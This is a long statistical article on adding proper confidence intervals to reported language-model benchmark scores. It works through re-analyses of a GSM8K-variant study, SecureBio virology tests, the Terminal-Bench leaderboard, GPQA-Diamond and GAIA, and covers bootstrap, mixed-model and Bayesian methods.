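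*Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, November 2024) re-analyzed the results. ICLR, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, also published the post, as *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. The models' individual answers were not public, so the re-analysis used the percentages in the paper's appendix. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, scored 53.0% on the 100 original questions, which is 53 right answers. It averaged 41.4% on the 5,000 new questions, which is between 2,068 and 2,072 right answers, so rounding makes no practical difference.

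Ivanova and colleagues examined four of the paper's claims. The first was that scores vary noticeably between the 50 new tests, although only names and numbers change. They replied that a model can follow the right steps and still make arithmetic mistakes, so some variation is normal. They used Wilson intervals to estimate how much variation to expect. Llama3-8b-instruct, a small model from Meta, got 74 of the 100 originals right, which gives an interval of about 65% to 82%. Its scores on the new tests ranged from roughly 69% to 81%, inside that interval.

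The second claim, that scores drop on the new versions, holds in a weaker form. Tests of it give conflicting results, for reasons discussed below.

Third, the paper reported that longer questions lower the scores and increase the variation between tests, and interpreted the extra variation as evidence that the models match patterns. The re-analysis gave a simpler explanation, which is that the variance of a proportion is largest at 50%, so scores that fall from near 100% toward 50% will spread out anyway. For GPT-4o-mini, adding two clauses to the questions lowered the average from 91.7% to 72.4% and raised the standard deviation from 2.0 to 4.6 points. The binomial formula predicts a rise from 2.8 to 4.5 points.

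This explanation is mostly convincing, but it doesn't fit every model. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct's scores on the longest questions had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, but independent answers to 100 questions should give at most about 5. Either these tests had fewer than 100 questions, or something else made some whole tests easier or harder than others.

The fourth claim held up completely. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added a remark that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer, every model did significantly worse. Even o1-preview, the best of them, fell from 96% on the original questions to 77.4%. With 100 questions, almost any statistical test would detect a drop that large. Ivanova and colleagues considered this the most interesting result in the paper, though they wanted further experiments, such as telling the models that some information might be irrelevant.

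### Three ways to test the same drop

For the second claim, Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test on each model. The test gives the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as unlikely as the one observed if the model were equally good at both sets of questions. At the 5% level, three of the 25 models (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2) did significantly worse on the new versions, and one (Llama3-8b) did significantly better.

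They also tested the models together. Because related models tend to succeed and fail alike, they chose seven less closely related models, the largest from each family, then repeated the test with the smallest from each. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the drops outweigh the gains in number and size, gave p = 0.047 for the large models and p = 0.078 for the small ones. With only seven models, one result can make this difference. Only Llama3-8b-instruct improved among the large models, but o1-mini also improved among the small ones. The post describes this as some evidence of a decline, "albeit weak".

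The final version of the paper contains its own significance test, which doesn't mention the post but is the nearest thing to a reply. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to compare each model's 50 new scores with its score on the originals. The difference was highly significant for every model except Llama3-8b-instruct and GPT-4o. In a footnote, they object that treating a model's answers as independent trials with one success rate involves assumptions that may not hold.

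The results for Gemma2-9b-it, a small Google model, show why the two tests disagree. The model got 87 of the 100 original questions right and averaged 79.1% on the 50 new versions, a drop of 7.9 points. The t-test divides this drop by the standard error of the average over the 50 versions, which is only 0.4 points, and gets about 19 standard errors. But it treats the 87 as exact, although the Wilson interval for 87 of 100 runs from 79% to 92%. With enough new versions, any drop would be significant under this test, however few original questions there were.

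Fisher's test allows for the uncertainty in the 87 and gives a p-value of about 0.06 for this model. However, it wrongly treats the originals and the new versions as unrelated questions. They share templates, so a template that is hard in one set is usually hard in the other, and ignoring this makes the test too cautious.

The printed figures allow a better comparison. If the original numbers were no easier for the model than the new ones, the original test would be equivalent to a 51st new version, and its score would vary as much as the other 50 do. Those 50 scores have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so the 87 is about 2.6 standard deviations above their average, with a p-value of about 0.01. That is fairly strong evidence for one model, though a few of 25 models could reach the 5% level by chance. This comparison also can't show whether the original questions were easier because the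 model had seen them in training or because their numbers were easier to work with.

Some of the printed figures are also doubtful. The paper gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same average and standard deviation on the new questions (25.6 ± 3.25), although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version also have identical figures (74.6 ± 2.94), with original scores of 61% and 74%. If somebody copied these figures from one row to another, the largest drop in the re-analysis and the only significant gain may both be errors. Checking this would require the individual answers.

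### What the individual answers added

The questions and many of the models are public, so other researchers could produce new answers. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the 25 models and kept a result for every question. They fitted a logistic model with a separate difficulty for each template, and estimated its uncertainty by resampling whole templates 2,000 times. Eight of the 20 models changed significantly between the original and new questions. Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 were among them, but Gemma-7b was not, which fits the suspicion of a copying error. The count of eight is not corrected for testing 20 models, of which about one would be significant by chance alone.

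The rerun also helped settle a dispute about the numbers in the questions. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the paper's example template couldn't reproduce its original question, which involved 62 toys, because the template allowed only totals of 100 or more. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini-instruct would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. The 4.5-point gap is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points, but the estimate comes from a single template.

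In the final version, Mirzadeh and colleagues say they needed somewhat wider number ranges to generate enough questions, and they argue that the models handle numbers of this size almost perfectly. Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of its calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. Over a problem with three calculations, that difference adds up to less than two percentage points, so arithmetic can explain only a small part of this model's drop.

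Other models were more sensitive. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers overall. When they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

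## Reports that show only variation between runs: virology tests and Terminal-Bench 2.0

In some older reports, the "±" after each score shows variation between runs, but readers can easily mistake it for a confidence interval. For example, the GPT-5 system card includes results from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group that tested the model's knowledge of laboratory work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4 ± 1.7% and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 42.0 ± 0.9%. OpenAI explains that these are means and standard deviations over ten runs.

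A standard deviation over runs measures how far a single run typically falls from the mean. If the scores are roughly normal, about two thirds of gpt-5-thinking's runs fall between 39.7% and 43.1%. The mean of ten runs is more precise than a single run's score. But the standard deviation doesn't measure how much scores would vary with different questions, because every run used the same ones.

### From a standard deviation to an interval

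For a mean m and a standard deviation s over k runs, the standard error of the mean is s/√k and the 95% interval is

m ± t × s/√k

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. It is 2.26 for ten runs, 2.78 for five and 4.30 for three.

For gpt-5-thinking, the standard error is 0.54 points and the interval runs from 40.2% to 42.6%. For o3, the interval runs from 41.4% to 42.6%. Both intervals are narrower than the printed "±" range, which is one standard deviation each way. A t-interval is always narrower than that range with seven or more runs and wider with six or fewer.

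These intervals cover only benchmark accuracy, but they are enough to check some of SecureBio's comparisons. SecureBio described gpt-5-thinking as slightly weaker than o3 on the tests with multiple-response questions. On the virology test, the 0.6-point gap is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, gpt-5-thinking scored 53.7 ± 3.2% and o3 scored 58.3 ± 2.1%. That gap is almost four standard errors, so o3 really was better on those questions.

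The t-interval can also shrink to zero width, like the Wald interval for 0 of 4. On the Fragment Design test, a version of o3 without the usual refusals scored 1.000 ± 0.000. Its score didn't change between runs, but that is no evidence that it would do equally well on other design tasks.

### Adding the uncertainty from the choice of questions

The card doesn't give the number of questions, which a reader needs to estimate accuracy on similar questions. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, published at the test's launch in April 2025, gives 322, as does the newsletter *AISN 52 an expert virology benchmark*. However, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a full test of 279 questions, 172 of which need images. The card dates from August 2025, four months after the launch, so 322 is the better guess.

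Suppose each answer is either right or wrong and p is the overall accuracy. The variance of one answer to a randomly chosen question is p(1 − p). It has two parts, the variance between questions (b) and the average variance between repeated answers to the same question (w). For N questions with k runs each, the squared standard error is

SE² = b/N + w/(N × k)

The spread between runs comes only from the second part, so s² = w/N. Since b is p(1 − p) − w, a reader can eliminate both unknowns:

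SE² = p(1 − p)/N − (1 − 1/k) × s²

For gpt-5-thinking, p(1 − p)/N is 0.000753 and 0.9 × 0.017² is 0.000260. The difference is 0.000493, which makes the standard error 2.2 points.

| Figure after 41.4% | What it measures |
|---|---|
| ±1.7 | Standard deviation of single runs, as printed |
| ±0.5 | Standard error over ten runs |
| ±1.2 | 95% interval for these questions |
| ±4.4 | 95% interval for similar questions, if there were 322 |

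gpt-5-thinking's interval for similar questions runs from about 37% to 46%, and the same calculation for o3 gives 37% to 47%. With 279 questions instead of 322, gpt-5-thinking's margin would be 4.8 points.

The subtraction relies on a standard deviation from only ten runs, and the true value could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the printed one. Without the subtraction, the margin is 5.4 points, which is, if anything, too wide. Partial credit for some answers would also make these margins too wide, because p(1 − p) is the largest variance that scores between 0 and 1 with mean p can have. Related questions would make the margins too narrow.

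SecureBio's main finding, that the models did much better than most of the human experts it compared them with, holds with either interval. The experts averaged 22.6% on questions chosen to suit their specialties, far below the low end of both intervals. A smaller difference is less certain. The version of gpt-5-thinking without the usual refusals scored 37.7 ± 1.9%, which is 3.7 points lower. That difference is more than four standard errors for these particular questions. For similar questions in general, it would be only 1.2 standard errors if the two scores were independent. But both models answered the same questions, so the scores aren't independent, and a proper comparison needs both models' answers to each question.

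The two margins differ even more on the text-only part of the test, where gpt-5-thinking scored 46.0 ± 1.8%. Assuming 107 questions, the number without images in the 279-question edition, the margin is 1.3 points for these questions and 8.8 points for similar ones.

A model's score on another occasion can also fall outside a rerun interval. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a forum post from the test's launch, gives o3's score as 43.8%, while the interval from the GPT-5 card is 41.4% to 42.6%. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of live models and may differ from those at launch. The questions may have changed too. Chance is another possible explanation, because if the 43.8% came from a single run, it would be only two standard deviations above the later mean.

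### The "±" on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 tasks that they must complete by typing commands into a computer. Each leaderboard entry is a model paired with a harness, usually run five times on every task. The leaderboard prints a margin after each score, but this margin reflects only the spread between repeated attempts at the same tasks.

Variation between runs is worth reporting for agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of programming problems, and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. However, it is a mistake to treat this variation as all the uncertainty in a score.

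Arithmetic can sometimes show what an unlabeled margin means. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for a revised version of the benchmark lists the top entry at 83.4% ± 2.2. With five runs of 89 tasks, the standard error from reruns can't exceed √(0.834 × 0.166/445), or 1.8 points, so the 2.2 isn't that standard error. A 95% interval that allowed for the choice of tasks would be at least 3.5 points each way. A standard error that allowed for it could be 2.2 only if the tasks were almost equally hard, and their difficulty varies widely. In the raw results for version 2.0 that simonw posted as *Terminal Bench 2.0* (2026), agents solved one task in 121 of 123 attempts and another in none. The ±2.2 is therefore almost certainly a 95% interval from reruns alone.

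Such an interval leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. In the same raw results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, run with a harness called Judy, solved 64, 62, 64, 63 and 67 of the 89 tasks in its five runs. The mean is 64, or 71.9%, and the standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points, so the t-interval is ±2.6 points. Allowing for the choice of tasks, with the formula from the virology test, increases the margin to ±8.6 points.

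### Messing's re-analysis

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) recalculated the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard's intervals from 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses. He ranked the models by their scores with one harness, Terminus 2. The published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of adjacent models. After he added the variation from tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

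His framework, "total evaluation error", treats every choice in an evaluation as a possible source of variance. Evaluators first run a small pilot that varies the items, the prompts, any judge models and the repeated runs. They use the results to estimate the variance from each source and from the interactions between sources. They then divide each variance by the number of items, prompts, judges or runs that the full evaluation averages over, and add up the quotients. The same estimates let them predict which change to the design would reduce the error most.

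On Terminal-Bench, harnesses take the place of prompts. A simplified version of the sum for one model's score, with N tasks, k runs of each and H harnesses, is

SE² = b/N + w/(N × k) + h/H

The first two terms are the same as before. The third contains h, the variance of the interaction between model and harness. A harness that raised every model's score by five points wouldn't affect their ranking, but one that suits some models better than others can. In the results that simonw posted, GPT-5.3-Codex led Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.0 points with both the Terminus 2 and Mux harnesses, but by 6.8 with Droid. Messing estimates the standard deviation of this interaction at 3.5 points.

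More reruns increase only k, which appears only in the second term. Claude Opus 4.6's results with Judy show how little this helps:

| Variation included | 95% margin with five runs | With unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | ±2.6 | ±0 |
| Reruns and tasks | ±8.6 | ±8.4 |
| Reruns, tasks and harnesses | ±11.0 | ±10.8 |

The last row uses Messing's 3.5 points with H = 1. Running four times as many tasks would reduce the middle margin from 8.6 to 4.3 points, but would reduce the last margin only from 11.0 to 8.1, because the variance from using a single harness would stay the same.

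Indeed gives a general form of this limit. If a share ρ of the variance lies between items, reruns can't shrink the interval below √ρ times its single-run width. In the Judy example, ρ is about 0.8, so even unlimited reruns would leave the interval at about 90% of its single-run width.

Reporting only the variation between runs is common. According to Messing, MLE-bench and PaperBench, two tests of machine-learning skills, also report the standard error across repeated runs, while SWE-bench reports no interval. He advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

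MLCommons, a non-profit that publishes its own AI benchmarks, paid Messing's salary for this work. He also discloses financial interests in AI-related companies and a forthcoming job at Google DeepMind. But a second analysis also supports the case against the published intervals. *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a public copy of the leaderboard data and a different method, a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks. It could not separate 24 of 25 pairs of neighboring entries, even though it treated each combination of model and harness as fixed.

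### The case for a fixed task list

However, a leaderboard can be just a contest on a published list of tasks. Benchmark accuracy is then the right target, and an interval that allows for other tasks is too wide. Nor does the interval need to allow for other harnesses when someone is choosing between two finished products, because each model comes with its harness. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* considers one standard harness usually enough for comparing models, although it finds that the choice of harness affects scores more than anything else.

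Messing concedes the general point elsewhere in his paper. He simulated evaluations with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers, using three judge models and five versions of the prompt. The true value was the average over all 15 combinations. An ordinary 95% interval from a single combination covered that value reasonably often with 100 matches but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because it had narrowed around the result for that one judge and prompt instead of the average. Messing's own interval covered the true value at least 95% of the time. But he notes that it does so too often on large samples, because it also allows for new judges and prompts that the simulation didn't include. For a fixed panel, he would hold the judges and prompts constant and resample only the matches.

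Similarly, the Terminal-Bench leaderboard holds the tasks and harness constant and counts only variation between reruns. Its intervals are therefore reasonable estimates of how much a model's score would vary across reruns of the same tasks in the same harness. They are misleading as evidence that one model is generally better at such work, which is how people usually read a ranking.

The task list is also less fixed than the objection assumes. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which corrected 28 of the 89 tasks. Some had depended on outside resources that later changed, some had too little memory or time, and some had instructions that didn't match the tests. The score for Claude Opus 4.6 with the Claude Code harness rose by 12.1 points, far more than an interval based only on reruns would cover. Terminal-Bench removed 8 more tasks and fixed 19 for version 4.0.

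The agents' ranking changed less than their scores. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of version 2.0, found a rank correlation of 0.958 between the old and corrected versions across 19 agents. The ranking was stable partly because 61 of the tasks didn't change, and even with a correlation this high, agents with adjacent ranks could have swapped places. The audit also found that replacing the Codex harness with Terminus 2 could lower an OpenAI model's accuracy by as much as 29.9 points. More time per task closed the gap, so the time limit probably caused much of it.

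Reruns can miss some variation even when the tasks, model and harness are fixed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher without resource limits than under strict ones, partly because fewer attempts crashed and partly because it could use approaches that need a lot of memory. Five reruns on the same hardware would not show this effect, and Messing's wider intervals have no separate term for it.

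The best way to add intervals to an older leaderboard is to print the rerun interval and the task interval side by side, each labeled with the quantity it estimates. The harness term needs more caution because it comes from other entries on the leaderboard, and six harnesses give only a rough estimate of a variance.

### Overlapping intervals don't prove a tie

Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant, so Messing's result for the 16 pairs doesn't mean that neighboring models are equally good. If two independent scores each have a standard error of 4 points, their intervals overlap until the gap reaches 15.7 points. But the standard error of the difference is √2 × 4, or 5.7 points, so any gap above 11.1 points is significant at the 5% level. When both models attempt the same tasks, an even smaller gap can be significant, because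 the effect of task difficulty partly cancels out.

A difference that isn't significant may still be real. The LessWrong post compared all 325 pairs of 26 agents and found no significant difference in 23% of the pairs. It called these pairs "statistically equivalent", but 89 tasks may be too few to tell the agents apart. The other 77% of pairs differed significantly, so the leaderboard is informative about agents that are far apart. If a reader has to choose between two neighbors, the higher-ranked one is still the better guess.

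To show that two models are practically equal, evaluators would first have to choose the largest difference that doesn't matter, such as 3 points. The whole interval for the difference would then have to lie within 3 points of zero. Based on Messing's estimate, that is almost impossible with a single harness. If the interaction is independent for each model, it alone contributes √2 × 3.5 points to the standard error of the difference, which gives a margin of 9.7 points. To reduce the margin to 3 points, evaluators would need at least 11 harnesses, even if the two models had identical scores and the tasks and reruns added no uncertainty.

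## Intervals recomputed from stored answers: GPQA-Diamond

Having a score for each question and run removes most of the guesswork from adding intervals, because readers can calculate the variation between questions directly. For the virology tests, they had to infer it from a printed standard deviation and a guess at the number of questions.

AI 800-3 (February 2026), the technical report behind NIST's summary, analyzes 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry), BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test of general knowledge). The simplest interval in the comparison uses the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found this interval much too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Running each question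 repeatedly narrowed the generalized-accuracy interval, and a statistical model of question difficulty narrowed it further.

### Two targets and their standard errors

Suppose a test has N questions and the model has a chance pᵢ of answering question i correctly in any one run. Benchmark accuracy is the average of these chances over the questions in the test:

benchmark accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)/N

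Generalized accuracy is the expected value of p for a new question, drawn at random from the population that the test's questions came from:

generalized accuracy = E(p)

The average score estimates both, but its error is different for each.

Let K be the number of runs per question, mᵢ the share of runs in which the model got question i right, and m the average of all the mᵢ. Only variation between runs matters for benchmark accuracy. A single answer to question i has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) × K/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate of it. Averaging over runs and questions then gives

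SE²(benchmark) = (1/N²) × Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)/(K − 1)

For generalized accuracy, the questions are a random sample too. The standard error comes from the spread of the question averages, as Miller recommends:

SE²(generalized) = (1/N) × Σ (mᵢ − m)²/(N − 1)

This formula needs no separate term for the runs, because chance differences between runs also spread out the question averages.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions with four runs each, a model gets 60 questions right every time, 30 wrong every time, and the other 10 right in two of the four runs, so it scores 65%. Only the 10 mixed questions contribute to the benchmark error. Each adds 0.5 × 0.5/3, or 1/12, so the standard error is √(10/12)/100, or 0.9 points. For generalized accuracy, the squared deviations from 0.65 add up to 20.25, so the standard error is √(20.25/9,900), or 4.5 points.

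| Calculation | 95% margin around 65% | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Variation within questions | ±1.8 points | These 100 questions |
| All 400 answers pooled | ±4.7 points | Neither target |
| Spread of the question averages | ±8.9 points | Questions like these |

Pooling all 400 answers is a common mistake. Miller warns against it because repeated answers to the same question aren't independent. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites a study of repeated programming tests in which the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for results on the same problems and about half as wide as it should have been for results on new ones. The pooled interval has similar errors in this example.

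The ±1.8 depends entirely on the ten mixed questions. If the model has an even chance on a question, all four runs will agree one time in eight, and two runs will agree half the time. On a short test with two runs, the two runs could easily agree on every question. The benchmark margin would then be zero, which is no more believable than the zero-width Wald interval for 0 of 4.

For generalized accuracy, the formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups, Miller's clustered standard error adds the products of the deviations within each group:

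SE²(clustered) = SE²(generalized) + (1/N²) × Σ (mᵢ − m)(mⱼ − m)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If the 100 questions were 50 pairs, and both questions in each pair had the same average, the margin would rise from ±8.9 to ±12.5 points. The benchmark margin would stay at ±1.8, because the pairs would be the same in every repetition.

Even when every answer is stored, a few runs can't determine what share of the questions a model can ever solve. The model in the example solved 70 of the 100 questions at least once, so its share is at least 70%. The stored answers give no useful upper limit, because four failed attempts at a question are weak evidence that the model can never solve it. Ye shows that there is also no useful upper limit on pass@k when k is far larger than the number of runs.

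### When each question has only one answer

Most older reports have one run per question. K − 1 is then zero, and nobody can calculate the benchmark formula.

Suppose a model got 65 of 100 questions right in its only run. If it always answers those 65 correctly and always misses the other 35, every repetition would give 65% and the benchmark margin would be zero. If it instead has a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, repetitions would vary by about 9 points each way. The stored scores are 65 ones and 35 zeros in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two.

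The ordinary interval from these scores is ±9.4 points. Like the wider interval for the virology tests, it includes variation both within and between questions, so it is appropriate for generalized accuracy. An interval for benchmark accuracy should include only the variation within questions, so the ordinary interval is too wide for that purpose unless all the questions are equally hard.

In the earlier example, if the model has an even chance on each of the 10 mixed questions, the score from a single run varies by only 3.1 points each way. The ordinary interval from one run, ±9.4 points, would be three times too wide for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, though, it is nearly as narrow as the interval from four runs, ±8.9 points. Running each question only once therefore loses little precision if readers want to know the model's accuracy on similar questions. Whoever adds the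 interval to an older report of this kind should label it as one for generalized accuracy, and can add that the margin for the test's own questions is probably smaller by an unknown amount.

### Resampling the questions

The bootstrap over questions estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. It works as follows:

1. Group the records by question, keeping all the runs of a question together.
2. Draw N questions at random from the N in the test, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
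3. Calculate the score on the drawn questions exactly as the original report did.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results.

For the example, the bootstrap gives about 56% to 74%, almost the same interval as the formula. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average on a large test. It is more useful for scores that would need an awkward formula, such as an average of subject scores or an F1 score.

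Step 2 should match how the test was built. If questions come in groups, the program should draw whole groups. If the test has a fixed number of questions per subject, it should draw separately within each subject. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a version for agents that operate apps. Within each app, the program draws scenarios, then environment settings, then runs. Because the apps stay fixed, the interval covers new scenarios in the same apps but not new apps.

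Analysts disagree about whether to resample runs as well as questions. For the same choice with texts grouped by author, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes resampling both authors and texts as the more conservative method. With repeated runs, resampling the runs too counts some variation twice, because the question averages already contain the chance differences between runs. In the example, this widens the margin only from ±8.8 to ±9.0 points, but the excess is larger when most of the variation is between runs.

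A bootstrap for benchmark accuracy keeps every question and resamples only the runs within each. It treats the observed success rates as the true ones, so with K runs per question, the variance is too small by a factor of (K − 1)/K. With four runs, the example's margin would be ±1.5 points instead of ±1.8. Multiplying the margin by √(K/(K − 1)) corrects this. A simple correction like this isn't enough for quantities related to pass@k. Ye simulated a bootstrap that also relied on observed rates, and its coverage was too low in 41 of 135 settings.

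Small tests are a problem for any bootstrap. Arawjo (2026) simulated many methods in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and warns against bootstrap intervals on tests with fewer than 100 items. His software, evalstats, reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items. The full GPQA-Diamond is large enough for a bootstrap, but the subsets for individual subjects may not be.

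### Modeling the difficulty of questions

A generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM, describes the difficulty of the questions with a probability distribution. In a simple version, the chance pᵢⱼ that model j answers question i correctly follows

ln(pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aⱼ − dᵢ, where dᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, aⱼ is model j's ability, and dᵢ is question i's difficulty. Software estimates the abilities and σ (the spread of difficulty) from all the models' answers together.

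Generalized accuracy is then the average of p over the distribution of difficulty. This can differ from the chance of success on a question of average difficulty. If a is 1 and σ is 2, the model answers an average question correctly 73% of the time, but its generalized accuracy is about 65%.

The gain in precision comes from assuming a shape for the distribution of question difficulty. In an ideal case, a test has 100 questions, and other models' answers show exactly how hard each one is. Difficulty is normally distributed, and the model solves every question below a certain difficulty and none above it. If it solves 65%, counting successes gives a margin of about ±9.3 points. An analyst who assumes a normal curve could instead estimate its mean and standard deviation and calculate the share of the curve below the model's limit. That gives a margin of about ±7.5 points, which is a fifth narrower.

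If question difficulty doesn't follow the assumed distribution, the interval can be too narrow or centered in the wrong place. The simple equation also assumes that the same questions are hard for every model. This assumption fails if some questions leaked into one model's training data, or if one model is unusually weak in chemistry. If questions share a passage or a topic, the equation needs another term for the group. NIST found the narrower intervals reliable "when well specified" and noted that a GLMM provides ways to check some of its assumptions.

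A GLMM doesn't help when a report covers one model with one run per question. Each question is then scored right or wrong only once, so every value of σ fits the scores equally well. A sweep of many models is more useful, even with one run each, because σ can be estimated from how often the models succeed and fail on the same questions. The fit also gives a rough interval for benchmark accuracy, but it will usually be too wide because one run per question isn't enough to separate a model's particular weakness on a question from bad luck.

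The method also extends to partial credit. A guide from tidyverse, a family of R packages, analyzes 225 answers from three models that each answered 25 questions three times. Answers are scored "incorrect", "partially correct" or "correct", and the analysis allows for differences in difficulty between questions. Using all three runs instead of just the first lowered the standard errors of the differences between models from about 0.52 to 0.39 on the log-odds scale. Three times as many independent answers would have lowered them more, but these runs repeated the same questions.

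NIST found from its difficulty estimates that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than its physics or biology questions. An interval for generalized accuracy therefore applies to new questions with the same mix of subjects, and a new set with more chemistry would probably give lower scores. The question writers' own ratings poorly predicted difficulty for the models, since questions labeled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert all had about the same median difficulty. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the ratings may be inaccurate even for people.

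### HiBayES and very small samples

When each group has only a handful of answers, an ordinary GLMM has too little data to estimate the spread between groups. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian alternative designed partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The method can include several levels, such as questions within subjects and subjects within broader domains, and each unknown quantity has a prior distribution. When a group has few results, the method also uses results from related groups, which moves the group's estimate toward their average (partial pooling).

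How far it moves depends on τ, the standard deviation between groups on the log-odds scale. For a group with n answers and a success rate near p, the weight on the group's own results is roughly

τ²/(τ² + 1/(np(1 − p)))

In their first two examples, Luettgau and colleagues use priors under which τ has about a 95% chance of being below 0.2. Near a score of 50%, a τ of 0.2 is a spread of about 5 percentage points. If τ were 0.2 and a group had five of ten answers right, its own results would get a weight of only 9%, so its estimate would come almost entirely from other groups.

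In Luettgau and colleagues' own data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a difference of 1.8 in log-odds, far more than the prior would suggest. The 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers were enough to outweigh the prior, but ten answers would not have been. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what results a prior implies before fitting the model, and argue that an explicit prior is at least open to criticism. For an older report with very few answers, the analyst should also publish the interval under a second, wider prior.

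With this much data, the Bayesian method used by Luettgau and colleagues gives 95% intervals almost as wide as the ordinary ones. For coding, their interval runs from 44% to 49% and the ordinary one from 44% to 50%. For reasoning, both run from 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues argue that ordinary standard errors are misleadingly narrow because their own 95% intervals for these scores were much wider, but they compared those intervals with bars of one standard error.

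HiBayES is more helpful on tests where a model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly never solves others. Luettgau and colleagues ran several models about ten times on each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test of AI agents. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time. A simple binomial model would treat 1,650 such answers as independent. If every task always gave the same result, there would really be only 165 independent results, and an interval for similar tasks would be about three times too narrow. Their beta-binomial model gives each task its own success rate θ:

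correct answers ~ Binomial(n, θ), where θ ~ Beta(φp, φ(1 − p))

Here p depends on the model, the task, its difficulty level and the reasoning effort. A small φ pushes the success rates toward 0 and 1, as in the GAIA data. This version fitted those data better than the binomial version did.

Fitting these models takes more care than resampling. The software draws thousands of samples in four separate chains, and the analyst has to confirm that the chains agree before using the results.

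The later paper *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical Bayesian models with the bootstrap. The Bayesian estimates of how much reasoning effort helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap over groups. This is useful when tasks are expensive to run, but a strong prior will also keep a wrong estimate stable. The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues are better evidence for such models because they measured coverage, although the simulated data matched the model's assumptions.

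### Finding and checking the logs

The files to look for are evaluation logs and per-sample outputs. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, writes logs that contain each question, run number, answer and score. The lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, saves individual answers only if the evaluator switched that option on. If the original files are gone, a spreadsheet with one row for each combination of question, model and run is enough, and evalstats accepts this layout. Columns for the question's group, the model's full answer, the correct answer at the time and any error message make later checks easier.

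Before calculating any interval, the analyst should try to reproduce the published score to the last printed digit. If the scores differ, the files may come from another run or another version of the test, or the published score may use different question weights. The analyst should also check the labels. In the Bayesian part of the tidyverse guide, one model's name appears as "NA" and the odds ratios are below 1, although they were above 1 in the earlier analysis. The software had probably switched the baseline model.

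An analyst can easily find missing items by counting the rows for each question. In the GAIA data, ten runs of 165 tasks should give 1,650 records for each model and setting, but there are 1,565 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 789 for GPT-4.5-preview. Such gaps do little harm if the evaluators stopped at a random point to save money, but they bias the score if hard tasks crashed more often. Suppose the log of a 100-question test has only 95 questions, and the model got 65 of them right. Its score is 68.4% without the missing questions, 65% if all five count as wrong and 70% if all five count as right. No confidence interval includes this uncertainty, so the analyst should report the range from 65% to 70% separately.

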